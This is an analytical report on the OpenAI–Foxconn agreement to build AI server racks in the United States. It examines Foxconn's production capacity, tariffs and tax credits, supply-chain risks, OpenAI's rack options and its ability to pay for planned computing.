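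GPUs with chips made in Phoenix could considerably raise the American share of the hardware's value. But if a chip is sent to Taiwan for packaging and returns inside a finished GPU, accountants could reasonably disagree about how much of its value is American. OpenAI and Foxconn promise more domestic suppliers and local assembly but set no percentage, so they could keep that promise while most of the money still goes abroad.

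### How many racks Foxconn can build

Liu's figure of nearly 1,000 AI racks a week, from November 2025, covers Foxconn's factories worldwide. It can be turned into data centres with a simple calculation. Suppose that a one-gigawatt site has 800 megawatts for computing, with the rest going to cooling and other needs, and that each rack draws 130 kilowatts:

800,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 6,150 racks

6,150 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 6 weeks of Foxconn's worldwide output

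The earlier estimate of 8,000 racks was higher because it counted cooling as part of each rack's 125 kilowatts and divided the whole gigawatt among the racks. Under the newer assumptions, ten gigawatts would take about 61,500 racks, or 14 months of production at Foxconn's full capacity. Altman's aim of adding a gigawatt every week would require six times that capacity. A gigawatt site would hold only about 3,500 racks that draw 227 kilowatts each, so Foxconn could fill it in three and a half weeks if it built these larger racks just as quickly.

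Liu's number is probably closer to a peak rate than an average. At $4 million each, 1,000 racks a week would be worth $208 billion a year, about twice the 2025 sales of Foxconn's cloud and networking division. Part of the gap could also come from customers buying the chips themselves, which would keep the cost of the chips out of Foxconn's sales.

The newer public figures give growth rather than weekly output. In November 2026 Foxconn forecast "high double-digit" growth in AI rack shipments for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Forecasts High Double-Digit Growth in 2027 AI Rack Shipments*. Without a figure for 2026 shipments, outsiders can't convert the forecast into a number of racks.

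Foxconn has not said what share of its racks it makes in the United States either. Around January 2025, a report summarised by TrendForce put North America's share of production, apparently of AI servers, below 15%. That figure may include Mexico, and the US share could have risen a good deal since then, given how much Foxconn has added in Houston. If American plants made 15% of Foxconn's 1,000 racks a week, they would need 41 weeks to fill the one-gigawatt site.

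Existing orders may be a bigger problem for OpenAI. Liu told CNBC that customers had booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half, which runs to spring 2028. Udinmwen describes production as fully booked through 2028, but the shorter period is closer to Liu's reported words. Unless the private contract reserves capacity, OpenAI might have to wait more than a year for racks ordered in late 2026. It could get them sooner if Foxconn expands faster than planned, or if a cloud company such as Oracle uses its own place in the queue to buy racks for OpenAI.

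### Foxconn's capital spending

Foxconn is spending more to ease this shortage. Its capital expenditure was NT$80.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *斥資逾17.5億！鎖定AI液冷機櫃商機 鴻海收購加州廠房*. Tu (2026) reported in *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* that Foxconn was keeping its target of more than 30% growth for the full year. It may spend more again in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *AI推升鴻海資本支出 美墨擴伺服器、越印拓多元製造* (2026). The money is going to AI servers, racks, liquid cooling and testing in Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and Vietnam.

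Foxconn's funding of Q-Edge, a manufacturing subsidiary it founded in Houston in 2000, is the clearest sign of how much money it is putting into the United States. Newtalk新聞 reports that Foxconn put $537 million into Q-Edge in October 2026, after about $188 million in August. Together, these payments exceed the $450 million investment that the Greater Houston Partnership had announced. However, Q-Edge can spend the money outside Texas, and it is also the buyer of the Santa Clara site.

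Liu is wary of over-investment, which he told CNBC "can ruin a company." He is therefore unlikely to add a factory just for OpenAI without an order.

### Robots on the line

Foxconn hopes automation will offset some of the cost of American labour. Its joint venture with Alphabet's Intrinsic aims to replace machines built for a single product with robots that software can adapt to many products. This would be useful for AI racks, since a machine built to assemble one generation of trays can become obsolete within a year or two. The partners announced the venture in November 2025 but did not say how many robots it would involve.

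In October 2025, Foxconn said it would use humanoid robots at its Houston plant for Nvidia's AI servers, as Reuters reported in *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025). Wei-Jiun Lee, a senior robotics engineer at Foxconn, said the company would deploy "fewer than 10" of them on a server line in mid-April 2026, according to Tuddenham and Sahota (2026) in *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*. Foxconn declined to say more about the scale, and the number in use remains unconfirmed.

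The robots Foxconn demonstrated have a wheeled base and fixed grippers. They do repetitive, predictable jobs: moving parts, fastening screws and handling materials. Lee said Foxconn had no timeline for giving them harder tasks. Joseph Tsa, a sales director at the automation company Solomon, thought humanoids might need about three years to become fully functional in real workplaces.

Even working around the clock at human speed, ten humanoids would supply only 1,680 hours of labour a week. Nvidia's simpler Vera Rubin tray saves about 34.5 hours of assembly per rack, so a factory building 49 racks a week would save about as much labour through the redesign. For now, OpenAI and Foxconn could probably cut American assembly costs more by designing a rack that is easy to build than by using humanoids to assemble it.

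Simulation is another form of automation. Foxconn used Nvidia's Omniverse software to design and simulate the Houston plant for Nvidia systems. Wistron did the same in Fort Worth, where its engineers checked the layout of the assembly lines and trained workers in a virtual factory before the real one opened. Simulation can prevent expensive mistakes, but people still have to install, test and repair the equipment.

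### The Wisconsin promise of 2017

Foxconn's record in Wisconsin is a good reason to be cautious about its American plans. In 2017 it promised to invest $10 billion in a factory for liquid-crystal display panels at Mount Pleasant and to employ up to 13,000 people. The state offered close to $3 billion in incentives, mostly tied to investment and jobs. Foxconn never built the panel factory. In 2021 it and the state replaced the original contract with one for $672 million of investment, about 7% of the original amount, and 1,454 jobs, about 11% of the original maximum.

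Foxconn put up several buildings, including one of about a million square feet, and later used the campus to make servers. Microsoft bought much of the surrounding land for data centres. The site has become useful, but not for the purpose or on the scale that Foxconn had announced.

Foxconn's current expansion has a firmer basis than its earlier plan for a panel factory in Wisconsin. That factory would have needed a new network of specialised suppliers, far from the companies that turn panels into televisions and phones. AI racks are already one of Foxconn's main products, and many of their buyers are American. Foxconn is also expanding in smaller steps, buying or leasing existing buildings and adding to them, so it can stop without leaving a $10 billion project half finished. Production has already started, and Apple was shipping servers from Houston within a year of announcing the plant.

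OpenAI and Foxconn did not promise a specific investment or number of jobs in their agreement, so, unlike in Wisconsin, there is no target to measure them against. The number of jobs in Houston is also much smaller than in the original Wisconsin plan, mainly because the investment is smaller. AI server factories create relatively few jobs for the money. The Greater Houston Partnership's figures work out to $750,000 of investment per job, almost the same as the $770,000 in the original Wisconsin plan.

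The main remaining risk is a slump in demand. Texas could contribute to a slump, because its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause approvals of new data centres until the state has stronger protections for local communities. Foxconn could still ship racks from Houston to other states, so a pause would hurt its customers' projects in Texas more than its own factories.

Published investment totals are also poor evidence of what companies will build. Kelly puts Taiwanese companies' planned investments in Texas at $5.3 billion for 2025 alone. 林 counts more than $7 billion for five manufacturers, while Wang (2026), in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*, counts only $2.9 billion for eight since January 2024. The totals cover different companies, periods and kinds of commitment, and Kelly warns that announced investments don't always reach the planned size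 or arrive on time. Foxconn's property purchases and payments into Q-Edge are better evidence, because the company has reported them as actual transactions.

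## Tariffs, tax credits and the reasons for building in the United States

OpenAI and Foxconn give four reasons for making AI hardware in the United States: a more resilient supply chain, faster construction, benefits for American workers and continued American leadership in AI. In OpenAI's announcement, Altman called AI infrastructure "a generational opportunity to reindustrialize America". Resilience is the most substantial reason. The claim about leadership is too vague to test, and the number of jobs is small for the money invested.

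The announcement doesn't mention import duties or tax credits, although either could affect the cost of a rack more than American wages do. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for a wider tax credit.

### Import duties in late 2026

The ordinary US duty on computers is zero under a 1996 international agreement. However, President Trump's administration has used several laws to introduce extra duties, which could affect Foxconn.

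The first is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports on grounds of national security. On 14 January 2026, Trump used it to put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and products containing them, starting the next day. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the duty covers a narrow set of goods not intended for use in the United States. GHY's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as targets and lists US data centres, research and repairs among the exempt uses.

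The exemption depends on where the hardware will be used, so a rack from Taiwan or Mexico can qualify. The data centre must be larger than 100 megawatts, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. At 125 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts is equivalent to 800 racks. OpenAI's large sites are far above this minimum.

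Importers have relied heavily on this exemption. In the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost entirely free of the duty, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. But a review that could remove the exemption was due on 1 July and had not appeared by 27 August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. In August the administration was considering a second round of duties that would cover servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. In late October CCIA still described the exemption as under review.

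Duties on particular countries have changed more often. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% duty that ran until 24 July, according to *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (張, 2026). In March it also began investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. Taipei Times reported that the investigations were widely seen as an attempt to rebuild the pressure that the court had removed.

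One set of investigations into imports made with forced labour led to a 10% duty on Taiwanese goods from 24 July. The duty exempts 2,231 products, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). Taiwan's government describes the goods subject to the duty as traditional industrial and farm products, so complete servers are probably exempt. 中央社's *美301關稅24日上路 專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) links to a report that more than 80% of Mexico's export products were unaffected by the July duties.

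The other set of investigations concerns excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that the practices of 14 economies were "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce. It proposed a duty of up to 15% for Taiwan, which would include the ordinary duty and would not be added to the July duty. The rate could be 25% if talks with Taiwan fail. None of the proposed duties are in force, and there is no finding on Mexico yet, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Companies can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings open on 25 January.

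The draft exempts servers, circuit boards, network switches and chips from Taiwan, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped on their own are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete rack could therefore enter free of duty while an American factory paid up to 15% on some of the parts for the same rack. The draft would penalise companies that assemble racks in the United States from Taiwanese parts, but it would help those that make power and cooling equipment there, as Foxconn plans to.

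### The agreements with Taiwan

Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on investment in January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. The memorandum matters more for AI hardware. According to National Law Review, it includes at least $250 billion in Taiwanese credit guarantees and preferential treatment under Section 232 tariffs for companies that verifiably expand American capacity. That treatment could be valuable because chips, computers and communications equipment make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. The guarantees could also make it cheaper for Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn to borrow for American factories.

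The United States has so far carried out only part of the memorandum. A notice of 28 May in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lowered duties on Taiwanese car parts and timber products, retroactively from 1 May, but stated that the trade agreement had not yet entered into force. The same day, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Washington had no timetable for chip tariffs but had already agreed to Taiwan's preferential terms, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says US has no timetable for chip tariffs* (2026). The better terms that Taiwan negotiated for AI racks therefore apply to a broad duty that the United States has not yet imposed.

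### The duty on a $3 million rack

In December 2026, the importer of a $3 million rack bound for a large American data centre most likely pays no duty. The table shows the duty that would apply if the rules changed, or if the July duty does cover servers.

| Situation | Rate | Duty on the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules, for a US data centre above 100 megawatts | 0% | $0 |
| July duty on Taiwanese goods, if it covers servers | 10% | $300,000 |
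| Proposed duty on Taiwanese goods, if the final version includes servers | 15% | $450,000 |
| January's chip duty without the data centre exemption | 25% | $750,000 |

Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has said how much more it costs to assemble a rack in the United States. If assembly takes 500 hours at $60 an hour, as assumed earlier, and Mexican labour costs $10 an hour, a figure invented for illustration, American assembly would add $25,000 in labour, or 0.8% of the price. Factories, electricity and training would add further costs. The best-known public estimate is for chips. AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. The same percentages of a whole rack's price would be $150,000 to $600,000, which surely overstates the cost of moving only the assembly.

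Even the top of that range is below a 25% duty, but the comparison overstates the duty that assembling in the United States would avoid. The January duty covers computer parts as well as complete machines, according to the tariff codes in Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. If the exemption ended and three quarters of the rack's value, $2.25 million, arrived in Houston as finished boards, Foxconn would pay $562,500 on the boards instead of $750,000 on the rack. Assembling in Houston would save $187,500, a quarter of the duty.

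This is still much more than the $25,000 of extra labour. If *q* is the probability that the exemption ends, American assembly pays for its additional labour when

187,500*q* = 25,000

or when *q* is about 13%. With $100,000 of extra costs, *q* would have to reach 53%. Tariffs therefore give Foxconn a reason to assemble racks in the United States mainly as insurance against a change in the rules.

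Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned chip duties and that others should expect to pay them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Foxconn could save the whole $750,000 if assembling racks counted as producing. That is far from certain, because the administration's stated aim is to bring chip production to the United States. GHY also describes the possible programme to offset duties as an incentive for domestic semiconductor manufacturing.

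### The tax credit OpenAI asked for

On 27 October 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. This tax credit covers 35% of the cost of building and equipping a factory for chips or chipmaking machines. Lehane wanted the administration to work with Congress to extend it to AI server production, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid, such as transformers.

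A wider credit would reduce Foxconn's risk. In the earlier invented example, Foxconn spends $200 million on a production line and breaks even if OpenAI is about 21% likely to buy. A 35% credit would return $70 million and cut Foxconn's cost to $130 million. The break-even probability *p* would then fall to about 3%, since 120 + 380*p* = 130. If the line were worth nothing to other customers, the credit would lower the break-even probability from 40% to 26%. OpenAI would find it easier to get a rack built to its own needs without promising to buy it.

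Data centres would receive far more money than factories. Liu's account of Altman's plans implies a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. A credit on the whole cost would be worth $17.5 billion per gigawatt, or $175 billion for the original 10-gigawatt Stargate pledge, which is almost nine times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The owner of a data centre would normally claim the credit, so OpenAI would benefit mainly through lower rents.

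The letter attracted attention during a dispute over federal support for OpenAI. In early November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a backstop for the company's borrowing. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. The dispute can't have helped the request for a tax credit, although a tax credit is a different kind of support, because companies receive it for building something, whether or not they get into financial trouble.

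It is unclear whether anything came of it. The administration can't extend the credit this far without Congress. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which created the credit, also requires companies to start construction by the end of 2026. A new line for OpenAI's racks would probably miss that date, so OpenAI and Foxconn would need Congress to extend the deadline as well as the list of eligible factories.

### The request for proposals of January 2026

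Eight weeks after the Foxconn announcement, OpenAI invited other manufacturers to offer much of the same equipment. OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026), published on 15 January, asked for proposals from companies that build, or are ready to build, in the United States. It covered three fields:

- For data centres, OpenAI wanted manufacturers of computing, power, cooling and supporting hardware.
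- For consumer electronics, it wanted modules, tooling and final assembly.
- For robotics, it wanted parts such as gearboxes, motors and power electronics.

The overlap with Foxconn's work is almost complete on the data centre side. OpenAI's list of what AI needs includes racks, cabling, networking gear, cooling, power systems, testing and assembly, which covers all four groups of parts that Foxconn is to make. Consumer electronics is also Foxconn's oldest large business, so Foxconn could have been a strong applicant.

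The request could help or hurt Foxconn. A small American maker of pipes or busbars might become one of the domestic suppliers that OpenAI and Foxconn want for their racks, but a rival such as Quanta might offer to build the whole rack. OpenAI gains either way, because it learns what American factories can make and at what price before deciding whether to use its option with Foxconn.

Like the Foxconn agreement, the request contains no firm orders. OpenAI wrote that the responses would inform its partnerships, purchasing and planning, and that "demand signals" could help manufacturers to grow. For a small company that needs a bank loan to build a factory, a signal is much less useful than an order. OpenAI reviewed proposals as they arrived, with a deadline of June 2026. It promised to contact selected applicants but not to publish their names, and it is unclear whom it has chosen.

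### Supply risks that American assembly can reduce

Assembling racks in the United States protects against some disruptions. A closed border or a strike at a Mexican plant would not stop a Houston factory from finishing racks, and a storm in the Pacific would delay only the parts. But concentrating production in Houston exposes it to hurricanes, so several American sites would be safer than one.

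The largest risk is still in Taiwan. A war, blockade or major earthquake there would stop American rack production once stocks ran out, because even the GPU chips made in Arizona have depended on Taiwan for packaging.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in any year there is a 3% chance of a disruption that stops foreign assembly for one month, and a 2% chance of one that stops Taiwanese chips for 12 months. The expected loss of production is

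0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 12 = 0.27 months a year

If moving assembly to the United States cuts the first probability to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.25 months. The number of disruptions falls by about 40%, but lost production falls by only 7%, because the rare chip disruption lasts so much longer. If the chip disruption lasted only three months, the expected loss would fall by 22%, from 0.09 to 0.07 months.

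Foxconn could keep a stock of chips in the United States, but four weeks' supply would cost $1.35 billion, at 150 racks a week and $2.25 million of chips and memory per rack. The stock would also lose value quickly, since Nvidia releases a new generation almost every year. Four weeks' supply would be enough to cover a late shipment but would help little in a blockade.

The plan for racks to accept "more chipsets" gives protection if one chip designer has a fault or a shortage, but this protection is limited because Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI all depend on TSMC. Intel is less dependent because it makes many chips in its own American factories, so Foxconn's agreement with Intel adds some resilience.

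Trade statistics can understate this dependence. Chang Chien-yi, president of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, told Focus Taiwan that Taiwan sends relatively few chips directly to the United States because many first go elsewhere for assembly into electronic products. Moving the assembly to Texas would not reduce Taiwan's role, but the figures would show more of it.

To reduce the main risk, the United States needs more chip production, packaging and memory of its own. The memorandum with Taiwan is meant to increase chip production. Rack factories could help indirectly by giving new American suppliers a nearby customer, but those suppliers would need years to replace what Taiwan makes.

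### The argument over tariffs

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that a 25% duty on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centres, which implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62% of their cost. For a gigawatt of data centre capacity costing $50 billion, the duty would come to $7.8 billion. Wagener calculates that it would put $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk, and that the United States would lose 474,000 jobs and about $180 billion a year. His June 2026 estimate was half as large because it was based on lower investment plans and an earlier period.

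CCIA represents companies that would pay the duty, and what it counts as "at risk" would not necessarily be lost. Foxconn's customers have already booked its capacity until at least spring 2028, so for a year or two a shortage of racks may limit construction more than their price does. The tax calculation is more reliable than the forecast of cancelled projects because it does not depend on assumptions about how developers would respond.

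Wagener also questions whether the growth in server imports from Mexico justifies tariffs. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times, and a tariff would raise their price further. That is a fair point about prices, but it is weak evidence of where the work is done. A server full of GPUs takes far more work to build than an ordinary server from 2019, so factories in Mexico may be doing more work for the American market while shipping fewer machines.

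Excess capacity is a poor description of AI hardware manufacturing. The US-Taiwan Business Council (2026), which represents companies trading between the two, argues that Taiwan's surplus reflects American demand for AI and data centre equipment. The US Trade Representative replies that Taiwan has repeatedly used industrial plans, state-led research and special financing to support high-tech manufacturing, harming American output and jobs, as 張 reports. Taiwan's support may well have helped its companies win this business. But manufacturers whose order books are full for more than a year do not have excess capacity, and the draft duty exempts most of their products.

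Christopher Gundermann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, objects to the November proposals more generally. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026), he argues that they will hurt American efforts to solve the problem of global excess capacity.

Supporters of tariffs can reply that much of a tariff's effect comes from the threat of it. If companies build American factories to avoid a future duty, the country gains the factories and data centre developers pay nothing extra. Foxconn's record is consistent with this but does not prove it. The company bought its largest known Houston property in March 2025, when Trump was already promising tariffs and ten months before the chip duty took effect. But it also had American customers asking for servers, which may have been reason enough. A threat is also a weak basis for building a factory that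 needs many years to earn back its cost, because tariff policy can change much sooner. The government was due to reconsider the exemption for data centres less than six months after it began.

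## Whether the option has led to orders

By 5 December 2026, a year after their announcement, neither OpenAI nor Foxconn had made public any purchase, prototype or delivery under the agreement.

The latest news came from Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, at the company's technology show on 30 October 2026. He told reporters that he had met Altman earlier that day and that the two companies would make an announcement once the details were confirmed, according to AsiaOne's *Foxconn working on a new tie-up with OpenAI* (2026). He gave no product, quantity or date. No announcement seems to have followed in the next five weeks, and accounts of Foxconn's results on 12 November by Morningstar and EconoTimes in *Foxconn Sees Cloud and Networking Exceeding 60% of Sales* (2026) mention no contract with OpenAI. That is not a long delay, since about five weeks also passed in 2025 between Liu's disclosure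 that he had met Altman and the announcement.

The new collaboration may not concern racks. AsiaOne writes that any deal would build on the 2025 agreement, but Liu isn't reported to have said so. A Foxconn unit will also reportedly assemble a phone for OpenAI, but an order for phones would be separate business and wouldn't be evidence that OpenAI had used its option on racks.

### How much the silence reveals

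Large orders for AI racks are hard to keep quiet in Taiwan. In July 2026 the Economic Daily News reported that SpaceX had ordered more than 13,000 GB300 racks from Foxconn (retold in 张, *鸿海首度拿下SpaceX AI服务器代工订单，规模达520亿美元*). At an estimated $4 million per rack, the order would be worth $52 billion. Foxconn did not confirm it, because it does not comment on individual customers, but the newspaper still had details of the order, including a delivery period from the second half of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. An OpenAI order of similar size would probably have leaked too.

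A prototype could easily stay secret, because it might involve only a few dozen engineers and a handful of racks, and neither company would have much reason to disclose it. An order placed by a cloud company for OpenAI's use would also be hard to spot, because it would look like any other order from that company.

SpaceX was also buying a finished product, Nvidia's GB300 rack, which Foxconn was already making. OpenAI and Foxconn started with no design of their own. If a new rack takes 30 months to develop, as assumed earlier, theirs would not be ready for volume production before spring 2028.

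A rough calculation shows how little a year without an order should change anyone's mind. Take someone who thought at the start that the design work had a 50% chance of going well. If it was going well, there was perhaps a 10% chance of a public order within a year, and if it had stalled there was none. After a year of silence, the chance that the work is going well is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

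A healthy project might have a 70% chance of producing a public order by the end of 2028. If none has been announced by then, the estimated chance that the project is healthy would fall to 23%. These inputs are guesses, but any reasonable values would make this second test much more informative than the first.

### How racks reach OpenAI without the option

OpenAI can get computing from Foxconn-built racks without using the option. It usually does so through a cloud company such as Oracle, which buys Nvidia racks and rents their computing to OpenAI. Foxconn has about 40% of the world market for AI servers. If it supplies the same share of the racks that OpenAI's cloud partners buy, it makes about 2,460 of the 6,150 racks in each gigawatt that OpenAI uses. At $4 million each, those racks are worth almost $10 billion. Foxconn's share of the racks OpenAI uses could be higher than 40%, because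 it is Oracle's largest supplier of AI servers.

OpenAI will also use AMD's accelerators, in its first Helios racks and in the capacity it will rent from TensorWave. Foxconn could benefit from this too, but only if AMD's customers choose it to build the racks or supply parts for them.

The third route is OpenAI's own accelerator, Jalapeño. OpenAI has the most influence over this design but will still depend on others to install the chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres "with Microsoft and other partners", starting in 2026.

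| Route | Who is likely to buy the racks | Foxconn's part | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia racks through a cloud company | Oracle and other cloud companies | Often the builder | In use |
| AMD racks | OpenAI's suppliers, such as TensorWave, or OpenAI itself | Not public | First racks in service |
| Jalapeño racks | Microsoft and other data centre partners | None announced | First deployment due by the end of 2026 |
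| Racks designed with Foxconn | OpenAI, if it uses its option | Designer and builder | No order made public |

Only the last route depends on OpenAI itself buying hardware, and even then it might prefer someone else to own the racks. The public terms don't specify whether OpenAI can transfer its option to a cloud company or a landlord. If it can't, the option suits OpenAI poorly, because it mostly rents.

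### Jalapeño and Celestica

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, which means running finished models for users. *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (OpenAI, 2026) names two partners for the chip: Broadcom, which handles its implementation and networking, and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer that contributes "board, rack, and system expertise". The announcement does not mention Foxconn.

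This is a setback for Foxconn because a rack for Jalapeño would have given it and OpenAI the most freedom to design together. The Jalapeño rack is also the OpenAI rack closest to production. In June, engineering samples were already running one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab at their intended speed and power. OpenAI plans several generations of the chip, so Celestica starts with experience that a later competitor would lack.

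Jalapeño is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip made for a particular use. Foxconn wants this kind of business and is working on ASICs with cloud customers. Liu expects growth in ASICs to accelerate as inference and AI agents become more common, according to EconoTimes. If he is right, Foxconn has missed the first generation of what may become a large product line.

Timing could explain the choice of Celestica over Foxconn, though. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement in October 2025, more than a month before OpenAI's agreement with Foxconn, and designed the chip in nine months. A rack has to be developed alongside its chip, so Broadcom and OpenAI probably needed a partner for the boards and racks before Foxconn had begun its work. Changing manufacturers halfway through would have risked missing the 2026 deadline.

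OpenAI's announcement leaves out at least one supplier, TSMC, which OpenAI chose to make its chips. It does not describe Celestica's role as exclusive, so Foxconn could still supply cables or cooling parts, become a second manufacturer if demand outgrows Celestica's factories, or work on a later generation. Foxconn could also build racks that don't depend on Nvidia by using the systems with Intel's processors and accelerators that Lee described in June.

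The first racks that OpenAI and Foxconn design together are unlikely to be the first Jalapeño racks. They could instead use Nvidia's or AMD's accelerators, over which OpenAI has less control, or a later OpenAI chip. A later OpenAI chip would give the company more reason to use the option, but would take longer.

### OpenAI's demand for computing

At 6,150 racks per gigawatt, OpenAI would need about 185,000 racks for the 30 gigawatts in Altman's $1.4 trillion plan of November 2025. That is about three and a half years of Foxconn's worldwide output at 1,000 racks a week.

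It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI has firmly agreed to, because its agreements overlap. Those with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which totalled at least 26 gigawatts when OpenAI announced them, cover whose accelerators it will use. The original 10-gigawatt Stargate pledge and the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI is leasing in Ohio cover where accelerators will run. A gigawatt of Nvidia racks in Ohio would count towards both kinds of agreement, so the sum of these figures, 46 gigawatts, could be far more than OpenAI plans to use.

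The agreements also cover many years. In Ohio, OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts, but only the first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028. If a fifth of those 800 megawatts goes to cooling and other needs, the rest can run about 4,900 racks of 130 kilowatts, worth almost $20 billion at current prices. The same power would run fewer of the newer racks, and each would be more expensive.

The option might eventually matter at a site like the one in Ohio. The buyer has to order racks well before the building opens, and with a booked-up supplier that could mean ordering in 2027. That buyer could be SoftBank's energy company, a cloud company or OpenAI itself, and any of them could choose an ordinary Nvidia rack instead of one designed by OpenAI and Foxconn.

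### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, much less than the $1.4 trillion it plans to spend. Comparing the two directly is a little misleading, since OpenAI does not have to pay the whole sum at once. A company that rents computing pays for it over the life of the equipment.

A simple estimate gives the yearly cost of a gigawatt. All the inputs are assumptions, starting with a construction cost of $50 billion:

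- Racks, chips and network equipment cost $30 billion and last five years, which comes to $6 billion a year.
- Buildings, power and cooling cost $20 billion and last 20 years, which adds $1 billion.
- Interest at 6% on an average debt of $25 billion adds $1.5 billion.
- Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion.

The total is $9 billion a year per gigawatt, before any profit for the owner. Thirty gigawatts would cost $270 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. All of that revenue would have paid for only about 2.2 gigawatts. The revenue figure is a year old, and a fast-growing company's revenue can rise a lot in that time, but OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other costs. If it spent half of its revenue on computing, it would need $540 billion a year in revenue to support 30 gigawatts.

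The estimate depends most on how long the racks last. If they stay useful for eight years instead of five, the hardware costs $3.75 billion a year and the annual total falls to $6.75 billion. If Nvidia's yearly releases make them uncompetitive after three years, the annual total rises to $13 billion. OpenAI and Foxconn could affect this number by designing racks that are easy to repair or refit with new trays.

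Outside money makes the plans possible for now. Nvidia's $30 billion shareholding and its support of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus total a little under 10% of $1.4 trillion, and the Ohio support is for a building project, not cash OpenAI can spend freely. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $105 billion would cover about two gigawatts, a quarter of what OpenAI has secured in Ohio.

Such support can also influence which racks are ordered. Nvidia has an obvious interest in having its own accelerators in a data centre it helps to finance. That would favour racks designed by Nvidia, which OpenAI can get without using its option. Foxconn could still build them, as it is Nvidia's biggest server maker.

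A buyer with limited cash has good reason to delay using its option. If OpenAI ordered 5,000 racks at $4 million each, it would commit to spending $20 billion, about as much as its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Renting the same racks would spread the cost over years and leave part of the risk with the owner.

### Testing the $50 billion a week

Liu said the gigawatt a week that Altman has described would be a market of roughly $50 billion a week. His estimate assumes a price of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, which is much more credible than the pace of one gigawatt a week.

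Altman's figures of $1.4 trillion and 30 gigawatts work out to $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Liu's $50 billion. The two estimates probably reflect the same industry figures, so this is only a weak check. The reported SpaceX order provides a more independent check. At 130 kilowatts each, its 13,000 racks would draw 1.7 gigawatts. If a fifth of the site's power goes to other uses, the site would need about 2.1 gigawatts. At $52 billion, the racks would therefore cost about $25 billion per gigawatt of site power. The other half of Liu's $50 billion would have to cover the network between the racks, the buildings, the power supply and the cooling, which is plausible for a complete data centre.

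Foxconn could compete for only part of that. It doesn't construct the buildings, and most of the $25 billion for racks goes to chip and memory makers. In the first nine months of 2026, Foxconn's gross margin was 6.10% and its net margin 2.45%, according to Hon Hai's *FY 2026Q3 has been approved by the BOD*. If it built every rack in a gigawatt site at those margins, it would make about $1.5 billion in gross profit and about $600 million in net profit. If it built 40% of the racks, its net profit would be about $240 million, equal to about 0.5% of Liu's market figure.

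The pace is the implausible part, because it would cost $2.6 trillion a year. In May 2026 Liu put the major cloud companies' capital spending at $700 billion for the year and said it might reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to Newswav's *Foxconn has immense confidence in growth momentum due to AI, chairman says*. Even if those companies spent the whole $1 trillion on AI data centres, they could build about 20 gigawatts, or one gigawatt every two and a half weeks, and OpenAI would be building well over twice as fast as all of them combined.

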